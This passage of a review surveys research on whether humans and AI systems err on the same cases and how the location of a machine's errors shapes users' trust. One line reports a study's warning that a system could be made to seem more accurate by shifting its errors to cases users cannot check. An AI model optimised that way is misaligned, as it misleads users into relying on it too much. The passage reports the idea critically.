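A large t can arise even if the software influences no one. A class labelled "difficult" may contain some cases that the reader and the software both usually get right and others that both usually get wrong. The reader would then tend to be right on the same cases as the software, even if the reader ignored every mark. Strigini and colleagues warn that only dividing the cases more finely could separate the two explanations, and that this may need a larger trial than anyone can run.

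### Labels, text and ambiguous cases

Machines can also learn human errors in training. Most image classifiers learn from pictures that people have labelled. If labellers regularly mistake one kind of animal for another, the classifier learns the same mistake. Occasional slips do less harm, because they vary and the correct labels outnumber them.

In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on small pictures in ten categories, such as cats and lorries, using labels from ordinary annotators who were right about 82% of the time. They used 13 training methods, most of them designed to cope with wrong labels, and the classifiers were right between 84.5% and 90.0% of the time. Since all the classifiers were more accurate than the individual annotators, they cannot have copied every error in the labels.

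Language models learn mainly from text written by people, so they can repeat misconceptions that are common in that text. A user who holds the same misconception will not notice the error. But the text also contains much that any one user does not know, so a model need not share that user's gaps in knowledge.

In a third kind of overlap, an ambiguous case points towards a particular wrong answer. Xu and colleagues found signs of this in mildly distorted pictures. When people misidentified such a picture, they often chose the same wrong category, and several models matched people's wrong choices almost as well as other people did. Xu and colleagues suggest that the distortion hides the true object and makes the picture resemble something else.

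Copied labels, shared misconceptions and false leads all raise h(x) and m(x) on the same cases, so they contribute to the covariance between the two. Measuring the overlap in errors does not show which of these causes produced it.

### Overlap in image recognition

The first measurements showed very little overlap between human and machine errors. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 neural networks with ten people on three kinds of altered picture: outlines, black silhouettes, and objects covered in the texture of something else. For the outlines and the conflicting textures, kappa between networks and people was close to zero. The networks, despite their different designs, agreed with one another more than people did. Networks that did better on ordinary photographs did not make more human-like errors on the outlines.

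Goel and colleagues describe a 2021 follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, as an early sign that models trained on more data make more human-like mistakes. When these models were built, people usually recognised distorted pictures better than machines did.

That advantage has since disappeared, at least on some tests. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data. They included mosaics made of other pictures, bent vertical lines and scattered stickers. Nineteen people each classified 600 pictures into 16 categories, with 2.5 seconds to look and 2 seconds to answer. The best model scored 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person.

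Kappa between the models and people ranged from about 0.15 to 0.45 (the paper's main text gives 0 to 0.4). Li and colleagues note that older models showed a similar range on other pictures, and conclude that the new ones have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. They also report other evidence that models and people use different strategies. At the highest strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object, yet some models still name it, probably from traces of background. On pictures covered in geometric shapes, the model with the best overall score was right 81.0% of the time, twice as often as the best person.

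The kappa range is hard to interpret, partly because unequal accuracy limits how high kappa can go. Given average human accuracy of 47%, kappa cannot exceed about 0.60 for a model that is right 67.5% of the time, or about 0.42 for the weakest model, which is right 19% of the time. Some observed values may therefore be close to their maximum.

On the other hand, mixing weak and strong distortions raises kappa, as does mixing easy and hard cases. If two observers were each right on 90% of lightly distorted pictures and 10% of heavily distorted ones, with equal numbers of both, and erred independently within each group, their kappa would be 0.64. Li and colleagues compared each model with a single list of human answers covering all five strengths, so part of the overlap they found may simply reflect this mixing. They also showed each picture to only one person, so there is no kappa between people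 to compare with the models' kappas.

The 2026 study by Xu and colleagues avoids both problems by comparing pictures of similar human difficulty and measuring agreement between people on the same pictures. It tested 31 models on 14 types of distortion, using existing answers from four people for each type and strength of distortion. On average across conditions, no model's errors matched people's errors as closely as people's errors matched one another's.

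The ranking of the models changed with the severity of the distortion. Under mild distortion, convolutional networks, which build up a picture from local patterns, made more human-like errors than vision transformers, which relate distant parts of a picture to one another. The transformers were nonetheless usually more accurate on clear pictures. Under severe distortion, the order reversed, and the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero when pictures were heavily blurred or noisy. Models trained on pictures with captions did well at both levels. Xu and colleagues suggest that language may lead these models to make the same confusions as people, but the models also differ in their training data and design, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of language.

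The difficulty of the pictures also affected which categories people confused with one another, and it mattered more than the type of distortion. A machine tested only on mild blur might therefore seem to make the same kinds of errors as people, but make quite different ones when the blur gets worse.

### When difficulty runs in one direction

Liu and colleagues tested whether pictures that are hard for machines are also hard for people, and vice versa. They first sorted pictures by how confident a classifier was, or by how many other classifiers got them right. The slope of machine accuracy was 1.00 on both measures, while the slopes for people were only 0.11 and 0.08. This means that pictures that were hard for machines were barely harder than average for people.

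They then sorted the pictures by human difficulty, measured by how long people took to label them and how much people disagreed about the label. This time, both people and machines did worse as difficulty rose, whereas people had mostly coped with the pictures that machines found hard.

The two results are compatible if most cases that are hard for people are also hard for machines, and many other cases are hard only for machines. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures are hard for a machine, and 50 of those are also hard for people. The machine errs on 40% of its hard pictures and 2% of the rest, while people err on 50% of their hard pictures and 5% of the rest.

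| Constructed example | Machine error rate | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures easy for the machine (800) | 2% | 5% |
| Pictures hard for the machine (200) | 40% | 16% |
| Pictures easy for people (950) | 8% | 5% |
| Pictures hard for people (50) | 40% | 50% |

People's error rate is 11 points higher on pictures that are hard for the machine than on those that are easy for it. The machine's error rate rises by 32 points between pictures that people find easy and those they find hard. Human difficulty is therefore a useful warning sign of machine error in this example, but an incomplete one, because 76 of the machine's 96 expected errors fall on pictures that people find easy.

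Carelessness probably also contributed to the low slopes. When Liu and colleagues combined three annotators' labels by majority vote, accuracy rose from about 82% to 91%. The vote therefore removed about half of a typical annotator's errors, and many of these may have been slips that had little to do with the picture.

The accuracies in the paper make it possible to calculate the overlap directly. One classifier, trained with the standard method, was wrong on 15.0% of pictures, and one annotator was wrong on 18.1%. Oracle choice between them would have been right on 95.8%, which leaves 4.2% joint errors:

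| Partner of the standard classifier | Partner's error rate | Joint errors | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 18.1% | 4.2% | 2.7% | 0.11 |
| Majority vote of three annotators | 9.0% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 0.14 |
| Another classifier | 10.1% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 0.56 |

The other classifier in the table was the most accurate of the 13, and Liu and colleagues had picked it because it added most to the pair under oracle choice. It still shared 76% of its errors with the standard classifier. The annotator made almost twice as many errors but shared far fewer of them.

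The classifiers might have made similar errors because they shared training data, so Liu and colleagues also trained them on labels from different annotators and, separately, with different network designs. In both tests, the classifiers' errors still resembled one another more than they resembled people's. For the test with different annotators' labels, they used test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, where a matching score of 50% would indicate unrelated errors. Pairs of classifiers scored at least 59%, while classifiers paired with people scored between 46% and 49%. Selecting pictures by whether an answer was right can itself change the apparent overlap, which may be why human and machine errors overlapped somewhat in the full test set but not in these. The difference between the classifier–classifier and human–classifier scores is more reliable than the exact scores.

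All of this evidence comes from small pictures in ten categories. Liu and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to other data or methods.

### Human difficulty and language models

The best-known evidence on how human difficulty relates to language models' errors comes from models that are now old. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 *Nature* paper, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on tasks such as addition, anagrams and science questions. They compared the models' errors with how hard people judged each item to be. Items that people considered easy were generally easier for the models too, which implies a positive covariance. But the larger and more heavily trained models still had no range of easy items that they could be relied on to get right.

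These findings concern models that are now several generations old, and they rely on people's judgements of how hard a task is, which may differ from the share of people who fail it. A person may expect a long multiplication to be hard and still get it right. To estimate the covariance between human and machine errors, researchers need to give people and models the same questions, as Shi and colleagues did with safety-related material.

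Newer models can still fail on tasks that people find easy, as GPT-5.5 did on Zhang and colleagues' visual puzzles. The puzzles show how large the gap between human and machine performance can be on selected tasks, but people got only about 4% of the puzzles wrong on average, so the results reveal almost nothing about how often human and machine errors coincide.

### Models that err together

Researchers have far more data on whether language models err on the same questions as each other, because public leaderboards store every model's answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two such sets of answers, one from 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other from 349 models on 12,032. For every pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

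In the first collection, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the wrong options would have produced a match 33% of the time. In the second, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Pairs matched more often if they came from the same company or had the same underlying architecture. Even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities, pairs of more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer.

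Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA, their measure of agreement beyond chance. They divided 130 language models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty did not explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger among models further trained to follow instructions.

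Faulty answer keys might explain part of the agreement between models' errors. Suppose that 3% of a test's reference answers are wrong. Those questions would account for about a tenth of the apparent errors of a model that scores 70%, but nearly a third for a model that scores 90%. Two accurate models would often agree on such questions because both had found the right answer. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others, which raises agreement above the random baseline. The shared errors can still do harm, but both effects make it difficult to say how far the models' reasoning has converged.

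Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. The differences between the models' ratings and the human ratings were strongly correlated across models, at about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because every model's difference is measured from the same human rating. If the human rater was too harsh on one CV, all the models would appear too generous on it, even if they had no shared tendency to rate CVs differently from people.

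A model is less useful for checking another when the two tend to make the same errors, because it may repeat a mistake instead of catching it. Kim and colleagues used accurate models to grade other models' answers and found that the graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models by accepting wrong answers they would have given themselves. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, nine grading models gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

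Neither leaderboard study compared the models' errors on those questions with people's errors, so this evidence doesn't show that models increasingly fail where people do. Two models could fail on the same questions and still share no errors with a person, just as machine B shared none with its user. The early image networks came close to this pattern, with high consistency among themselves and almost none with people. For Liu and colleagues' classifiers, the overlap with another machine, measured by kappa, was about five times the overlap with an annotator.

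Models' errors could also converge with both one another's and people's, if the same difficult questions were the only ones that models and people still got wrong. Telling the two possibilities apart would require human answers to the questions that the best models still get wrong.

### Whether machine errors cluster

Schneier and Sanders argued that language models make mistakes at seemingly random times and not around particular topics. If that were literally true, m(x) would be the same for every case. Its covariance with anything else, including the errors of a second machine, would then be zero, so two models would fail together no more often than expected by chance.

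The evidence contradicts this strong version of the claim. Liu and colleagues' two classifiers were both wrong five times as often as expected by chance, and Goel and colleagues found that language models from different developers agree more often than expected by chance. These results are possible only if some cases are harder than others for machines in general. Kim and colleagues found that models favour the same wrong options, which suggests that the content of the mistakes is also far from random.

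A weaker version is more plausible, in which machine errors cluster, but not where people would think to look. The low slopes for human accuracy in Liu and colleagues' study fit this, since a picture that most classifiers get wrong may look ordinary to a person. So does the failure of Zhou and colleagues' models to get every easy item right. Someone who judges difficulty by human standards will see no reason for errors among easy cases, and may call them random.

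A model's errors can cluster on certain questions even if its answers to the same question vary between attempts. If a model fails on 30% of attempts at one question and 1% of attempts at another, its errors are still concentrated on the first. The studies of overlap used pictures and multiple-choice questions, where researchers can mark every answer. In ordinary conversation, errors may cluster less strongly or in different ways. Schneier and Sanders's essay is about everyday use and describes how errors seem to a user who meets them one at a time. A cluster is of little help to such a user until someone has found a way to describe it.

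## Trust after errors on easy and on hard tasks

A machine's error on a case that people find easy is likely to surprise its user. To find out whether such errors also reduce trust more than errors on hard cases do, an experimenter has to keep the number of errors the same and move them between easy and hard cases. If the number changes too, any difference in trust may be due to the machine's overall accuracy.

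### A detection aid that misses easy targets

In an early test published in 2006, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson gave participants an automated aid to help them spot targets. Their first study compared two versions of it, one that overlooked only easy targets and one that overlooked only hard ones. People whose aid missed easy targets trusted it less and disagreed with it more often on the difficult trials. Their distrust was misplaced, because an aid that misses only easy targets is the better guide on difficult trials. These participants also needed less evidence before reporting a target and performed worse overall.

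In the second study, the aid erred either only on difficult trials or on both difficult and easy ones, and its errors were either misses or false alarms. Errors on easy trials again lowered trust and agreement with the aid on the difficult trials. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

The second design isolates the effect of error location only if both aids made the same number of errors. Suppose one aid makes 20 errors, all on difficult trials. If the other makes those 20 plus 10 on easy trials, it deserves less trust wherever the extra errors fall. The comparison would be fair if the second aid made 10 errors on difficult trials and 10 on easy ones. The first study likewise needs equal numbers of misses in its two groups. Unequal numbers could explain a lower opinion of the aid in general, but they would not justify doubting it on the trials it got right.

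### Errors that people do not notice

In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2022), Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues fixed the exact number of errors. They used sentences from people's descriptions of a jacket or a laptop, so they knew the right label for each one. A separate group of 54 people labelled the sentences to measure their difficulty. Everyone correctly labelled the easy sentences, such as one about pockets and a hood. About 70–80% were right on the difficult sentences, and 40–60% on those the paper calls impossible, such as "I am going to buy a new cheap one".

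In the main experiment, three fictitious classifiers each labelled the same 30 sentences, ten of each kind. Each made eight errors, all on one kind of sentence, so each was 73% accurate. Participants said whether they agreed with each label and afterwards estimated how many labels had been correct. They received no feedback, and the researchers did not tell them whether a person or a machine had chosen the labels. Of the 225 participants, 135 judged these three classifiers, 45 per classifier. The other 90 judged two flawless classifiers, one of which labelled the same 30 sentences.

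| Classifier's errors | Labels participants rejected | Errors they estimated | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight, on easy sentences | 10.8 | 10.2 | 66% |
| Eight, on difficult sentences | 6.3 | 8.1 | 73% |
| Eight, on impossible sentences | 4.2 | 6.6 | 78% |
| None, same sentences | 3.3 | 5.4 | 82% |

(The two middle columns convert the paper's percentages into numbers of sentences out of 30.)

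Perceived accuracy differed significantly between every pair of the three imperfect classifiers. When participants rated performance from 1 to 7, the classifier that erred on impossible sentences scored 5.87, significantly higher than the other two. Those scored 5.29 and 5.49 and did not differ significantly from each other.

Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes come to mind more easily and so weigh more in the final judgement. A simpler explanation, judging by the labels participants rejected, is that they did not notice many of the harder errors. On the easy sentences, where eight of the ten labels were wrong, they accepted 21% of the labels, close to the 20% that were correct. On the impossible sentences, where eight were also wrong, they accepted 67%. Several participants wrote that they had accepted the given label when in doubt. Those who saw the easy errors later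 estimated slightly fewer errors than they had flagged, so there is no sign that they remembered more obvious mistakes than they had noticed.

Participants estimated the flawless classifier's accuracy at 82%. Eight errors lowered this estimate by 16 points when they were on easy sentences, 9 when they were on difficult ones and only 4 when they were on impossible ones, although true accuracy fell by 27 points each time. The 73% estimate for errors on difficult sentences matched the true accuracy because participants overlooked many of the wrong labels but also doubted some of the right ones, and the two mistakes cancelled out.

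A developer could therefore make a classifier seem more accurate by moving its errors to cases that users cannot check. Papenmeier and colleagues warn that training systems for perceived accuracy could mislead users into relying on them too much.

### Errors followed by feedback

If overlooked errors fully explained the effect of location, the effect should disappear once people learn the right answers. Participants in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) judged from a photograph whether someone was over 21, from a profile whether a defendant would reoffend, or from a summary whether a speed dater wanted to meet the other person again. They answered before and after seeing the machine's advice. After each of the first 25 cases, they received feedback on both their own answer and the machine's. They then judged another 25 cases without feedback,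 with 10 cents at stake on each.

The researchers had first asked 305 people to judge the same cases without advice. They used those answers to build three kinds of decision aid with equal accuracy. One made its errors on the cases people most often got wrong, another on the cases people most often got right, and the third at random. Each kind had two versions, one as accurate as a human majority vote (60% to 76%, depending on the task) and one that was 84% accurate. Averaged over the tasks and versions, each kind's true accuracy was about 75%.

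| Where the aid erred | Perceived accuracy | Participant first disagreed with the advice | Took opposing advice | Took it when it was right | Took it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where people usually err | 74% | 26% | 43% | 47% | 34% |
| At random | 72% | 44% | 31% | 37% | 21% |
| Where people are usually right | 68% | 57% | 26% | 36% | 12% |

(The perceived accuracies and the last two columns follow from the paper's regression estimates.)

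The 596 participants in this experiment still thought less of the aid that erred where people are usually right, so noticing errors cannot be the whole explanation. These unfamiliar errors lowered perceived accuracy compared with random ones, but familiar errors did not significantly raise it. Participants rated the versions that were right 84% of the time about 14.5 points higher than the less accurate versions, which were right 67% of the time on average. The 6-point gap between familiar and unfamiliar errors was therefore about as large as the effect of losing 7 points of true accuracy.

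The figures for advice should be compared with care, because the two aids contradicted people on different cases. The aid with unfamiliar errors erred where people are usually right, so much of its bad advice came on cases where participants had good reason to be confident. They took that bad advice only 12% of the time, compared with 21% for the aid with random errors. They took good advice from the two aids at almost the same rate, 36% and 37%. Most of the resistance to the aid with unfamiliar errors was therefore justified, unlike the distrust in Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson's experiments. Some misplaced distrust may not show in these figures, because this aid gave more of its good advice on hard cases, where people have most to gain from changing their minds.

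People also switched to the aid's answer more often overall when its errors were unfamiliar, in 15.0% of all cases compared with 11.1% when they were familiar. The aid with unfamiliar errors contradicted people more than twice as often as the other aid.

### Bids for an AI tool

The experiment by Anthis and colleagues tested a generative tool instead of advice. Its 577 participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts. The simplest was a chain of three boxes, and the most complex had seven boxes and a branch or similar complication. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants earned 10 cents for each correct prediction of whether the tool would succeed, and then saw a summary of its results.

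Next, they bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The researchers used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, in which the participant states the most they would pay and the computer then draws a random price. If the price is no higher than the bid, the participant pays the drawn price and uses the tool. Otherwise they pay nothing and do not use it.

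Under these rules, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, because their bid affects only whether they buy, not the price. Someone who expects the tool to succeed half the time, and is indifferent to risk, values the chance at 25 cents. If they bid 15 cents and the price is 20, they miss a chance they would have gained from buying. If they bid 35 and the price is 30, they pay 5 cents more than the chance is worth to them.

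Participants bid an average of $0.27 after seeing one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. If they were indifferent to risk, these bids imply that they expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%. The tool had succeeded on 90%, 70% and 50% of the demonstrations, so the expected rate fell much less than the demonstrated rate. Participants may have bid less to avoid risk. They also had to write their own prompts, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool's.

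Error location made even less difference. The mean bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues had predicted a difference in this direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.161). They had also expected location to matter more after several errors than after one, but found no sign of this (p = 0.733).

One result favoured the original prediction. Before and after the experiment, participants rated how well they expected AI to perform for them. The change in these ratings differed by 0.09 points between the easy-error and hard-error groups, with a standard error of 0.05 and a p-value of 0.036. That test was one-sided, so it covered only a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07.

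Anthis and colleagues also preregistered two margin tests of whether easy errors are at least as damaging as two additional hard errors. If they are, people who had seen three easy errors should bid no more than people who had seen five hard ones. The prediction counted as supported if the easy-error group's mean bid was less than 5 cents above the other group's. This comparison passed (p = 0.016), but the equivalent comparison of one easy error with three hard errors narrowly failed (p = 0.050).

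The successful comparison does not show that easy errors are especially damaging. Two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so the true difference would fall within the 5-cent margin even if location had no effect. A margin smaller than the effect of two errors would have made the test stricter. The failed comparison is not evidence against the prediction either, because its result was very close to the usual threshold. (The paper gives the difference in the successful comparison as −$0.02, but the reported test statistic fits +$0.02.)

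In an exploratory analysis, the location of errors did seem to matter to participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI. After five errors, those who had seen the tool fail on hard diagrams bid roughly 10 cents more than those who had seen it fail on easy ones. Anthis and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, but the standard errors are surprisingly low for such a small part of the sample. The analysis may have treated each person's repeated bids as independent, which would make the effect look more certain than it is.

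### Why the results differ

The effects in the two experiments are closer in size than one would guess from their p-values. In Anthis and colleagues' data, each additional error lowered bids by about 1.5 cents on average. The difference between easy and hard errors was 1 to 1.5 cents, equivalent to somewhat less than one extra error in ten tasks, or 7 to 10 points of accuracy. In Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' experiment, the difference was equivalent to about 7 points. Both conversions are rough, but they give no reason to think that people minded easy errors in only one of the experiments.

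Low statistical power may therefore plausibly be part of the explanation. Anthis and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of about 5 cents, nearly as much as bids fell when the number of errors rose from one to five. Their results are compatible with anything from a 1-cent effect in the opposite direction to an effect of about 4 cents in the predicted direction. A large aversion to easy errors is therefore unlikely in this setting, but a modest one remains possible.

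The experiments also measured different outcomes. Because bids also reflect people's attitudes to risk, they may have been too noisy to show a small effect. But trust ratings and behaviour are sometimes closely related. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) grouped interactions with an AI assistant by the user's last reported level of trust. Across these groups, the correlation between trust and accepting the assistant's help was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task. Averaging over groups hides much of the variation between individuals, so the link for any one person would be weaker. Users with low trust were also the most likely to turn down help they should have accepted.

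Averaging the bids may have hidden a response to the location of the errors. The new diagrams ranged from simple to complex. Someone who had noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams would sensibly bid less on those than on complex ones, and someone who had seen the opposite pattern would do the reverse. Both could have the same mean bid despite responding strongly to location. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson looked at difficult trials separately, so they could see distrust spread from one kind of trial to the other.

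Participants may also have been less sure what counts as an easy diagram. In the other experiments, people judged every case themselves and could compare the machine's answer with their own. Anthis and colleagues' participants expected to need more attempts for complex diagrams, so they recognised the difference in difficulty. But someone who has never used such a tool may not find a failure to draw three boxes as absurd as calling a hooded jacket a laptop.

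The order of errors could have distorted the result. *Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid* (2006), a doctoral dissertation, found that perceived reliability and trust were lower when errors had occurred more recently. To guard against this effect, Anthis and colleagues showed some participants the diagrams from easiest to hardest and others from hardest to easiest.

Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing two properties of an error pattern. *Alignment* is how well the pattern matches what the user expected, and *clarity* is how certain the user is about what the tool can and cannot do. In their account, reliance depends on expected performance and clarity, while alignment matters mainly because a familiar pattern takes fewer examples to learn. All the errors in their experiment fell at one end of the difficulty range, so the pattern was about equally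 easy to see in both groups, which would explain the similar bids if clarity matters more than alignment.

They expect errors with no visible pattern to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues' data offer a partial test and suggest the opposite. Participants rated the aid with random errors as more useful, accurate and predictable than the one that erred where people are usually right. The test is imperfect because nobody told participants which cases most people get right, so they may not have recognised the second aid's pattern. Some of the random errors also fell on hard cases, where people would expect them. A proper test would vary alignment and clarity separately, as Anthis and colleagues propose.

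Showing people a machine's limits may improve their opinion of it without improving their decisions. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025) had participants monitor image classifiers that performed poorly. When a classifier reported low confidence on images outside its training, participants thought better of how it worked and decided faster, but they performed worse.

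People may also have a sensible reason to react strongly to an easy error. If they assume that machines struggle with the same things people do (known as human projection), they will take a failure on an easy case as a sign of worse failures on hard ones.

### Algorithm aversion

Research on *algorithm aversion* compares how people's trust in algorithms and in humans changes after errors. The term became widely known through a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey. In their experiments, people who saw an algorithm and a human make the same mistake lost confidence in the algorithm more quickly, and then often chose the human even when the algorithm was more accurate. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests one possible reason is that users want perfect predictions from an algorithm and have little tolerance for its mistakes. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*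 (2025) describes the opposite preference, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people follow the same advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person, and argues that which attitude prevails depends on the context.

Some recent work uses the term "algorithm aversion" more broadly, so its figures do not show whether people punish machine errors more than identical human ones. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with people at the US Military Academy at West Point, and counted any rejection of correct advice as algorithm aversion. The rates were 45.1% and 44.4%, respectively. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. People can reject correct advice without having seen the adviser err, perhaps because they are confident in their own answer, and they might also have rejected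 the same advice from a person. The paper suggests that future studies measure aversion more directly, for instance by recording trust before and after people see the advice.

Unlike tests of algorithm aversion, which compare a person and a machine making the same mistake, the experiments on error location keep the adviser the same and change where it errs. Papenmeier and colleagues' participants did not know whether a person or a machine had labelled the sentences, so a harsher standard for machines cannot explain the differences in perceived accuracy.

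The two effects are easy to confuse because machines often make mistakes that few people would make. A user who abandons a system after an absurd error may object to the error more than to the machine, and might react the same way to a colleague who made it. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that some of the apparent preference for human advisers may reflect expectations about how advisers behave. An experimenter could separate the two effects by telling half the participants that a set of answers came from a person and the other half that the same answers came from a machine, and by placing the errors on easy cases for half of each group and on hard cases for the rest.

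## What people infer from the errors they have seen

A user who has seen a system fail at one task has to decide whether to trust it with the next, which is usually different. Nobody can test a chatbot on everything they might ask it, so people generalise from the few answers they have seen. Two users who have seen the same number of errors may therefore expect quite different things, depending on which tasks the system failed at.

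### How one failure becomes a belief about ability

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) describe these generalisations with an "ability model". Someone who reasons this way assumes that a person or machine has one level of ability in a subject, and that each task has one level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Modern school tests use models of this kind to estimate pupils' ability.

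In the ability model, a failure on an easy question is more informative about a pupil's ability than a failure on a hard one. Strong pupils hardly ever fail easy questions, so an easy failure points to a weak pupil, whereas strong and weak pupils both fail hard questions fairly often. Successes are more informative on hard questions, because almost everyone gets the easy ones right.

In a constructed example, a strong agent fails 2% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, while a weak agent fails 20% and 70%. An observer who thinks the two equally likely sees a single result. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent is strong is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20), or 9%, after an easy failure. After a hard failure it is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.70), or 36%. The observer can then work out how well the agent should do on its next task:

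| Result seen | Belief that the agent is strong | Expected success on an easy task | Expected success on a hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 89% | 45% |
| Easy failure | 9% | 82% | 33% |
| Hard failure | 36% | 87% | 41% |
| Easy success | 55% | 90% | 47% |
| Hard success | 67% | 92% | 50% |

People expect less of a machine on hard tasks after it fails at an easy task than after it fails at a hard one. In Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson's experiments, participants distrusted an aid on difficult trials because it had missed easy targets.

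The example has this pattern because the strong agent's failure rate, as a fraction of the weak agent's, rises with difficulty, from 0.1 on easy tasks to 0.57 on hard ones. (As printed, the paper's formal condition on failures runs in the opposite direction and would make the hard failure more damaging. Its predictions need the version given here, which also holds for the logistic curves common in school testing.)

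Now suppose that a machine's failures are unrelated to what people find hard. A strong machine fails 21% of both easy and hard tasks, and a weak one fails 45%. If half the tasks are easy, these averages are the same as before. Any failure now lowers the belief that the machine is strong from 50% to 32%. An observer who still judged this machine by human difficulty would react far too strongly to a failure on an easy task, lowering the belief to 9%, and slightly too weakly to one on a hard task, lowering it to 36%.

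Dreyfuss and Raux call this mistake *human projection*, and they allow for degrees of it:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the machine

When λ is 1, a person assumes that exactly the same things are hard for the machine as for people. When λ is 0, they correctly judge what is hard for the machine. When λ is in between, they have an unreliable impression of what is hard for the machine, so they combine it with what they know about what is hard for people. The less reliable the impression, the closer λ should be to 1.

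### Beliefs about ChatGPT's mathematics

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for humans was a poor guide to a machine's performance. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school mathematics test, at levels from fourth grade to high school. They recruited adults online to attempt the problems and measured each problem's difficulty by the share who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 attempted each problem once.

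ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems, and people solved 67%. People solved about 95% of the easiest tenth and 21% of the hardest tenth, while ChatGPT failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty. Its success rate fell by about 0.1 percentage points for each point of difficulty for people, which is not significantly different from zero.

In the belief experiment, 222 participants made predictions about a randomly chosen person and 911 made predictions about ChatGPT. Each participant tried ten problems and estimated, for each one, the percentage chance that the person or ChatGPT had answered it correctly. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions. The researchers did not mention AI to those predicting for a person, or human test-takers to those predicting for ChatGPT, so the instructions did not prompt participants to compare the two.

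Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. They overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. Their predictions accounted for 39% of the variation in people's success but only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's.

For every ten-point increase in human difficulty, the success rate participants expected fell by 6.7 points for people and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The shallower slope for ChatGPT looks like partial projection, but it may only mean that participants thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics. Among the 10% of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope for people was 3.5 points, nearly the same as for ChatGPT.

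Participants then gave a prediction for one more problem, always a hard one. They saw whether the person or ChatGPT had solved a different problem, then gave their prediction again. In this part of the analysis, 231 participants judged people and 809 judged ChatGPT. The regression estimates imply that beliefs about ChatGPT rose about 13 percentage points more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one, but fell only about 5 points more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one. For people, the gaps were about 16 and 11 points.

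So the evidence that easy failures are especially damaging is weaker than the evidence that hard successes are especially impressive. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also generalise directly between similar problems. Participants always made predictions about a hard problem, so a failure on another hard problem may have seemed more relevant than a failure on an easy one, which would have partly offset the effect of projection. An experiment that also asked for predictions about easy problems could separate the two effects.

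### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing use

Projection can also distort decisions about which tasks to give a machine. In Dreyfuss and Raux's delegation experiment, people solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. So the best policy was to give the AI the hard problems and leave the easy ones to people.

A person who projects fully cannot settle on this policy. Suppose they start with it and see the AI solve 66% of problems that most people get wrong. Under the ability model, the AI must then be more able than people, and therefore better at easy problems too, so they hand over the blue problems as well. The AI's 66% there is worse than the human rate, but the person looks for the one level of ability that best fits all the results instead of judging blue problems separately. With logistic curves, that level would imply success on 90% of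 blue problems and 42% of green ones, still better than people on both, so they continue to use the AI for everything. If the AI had done worse overall, the best-fitting ability would have fallen below the human level and they would have stopped using it completely.

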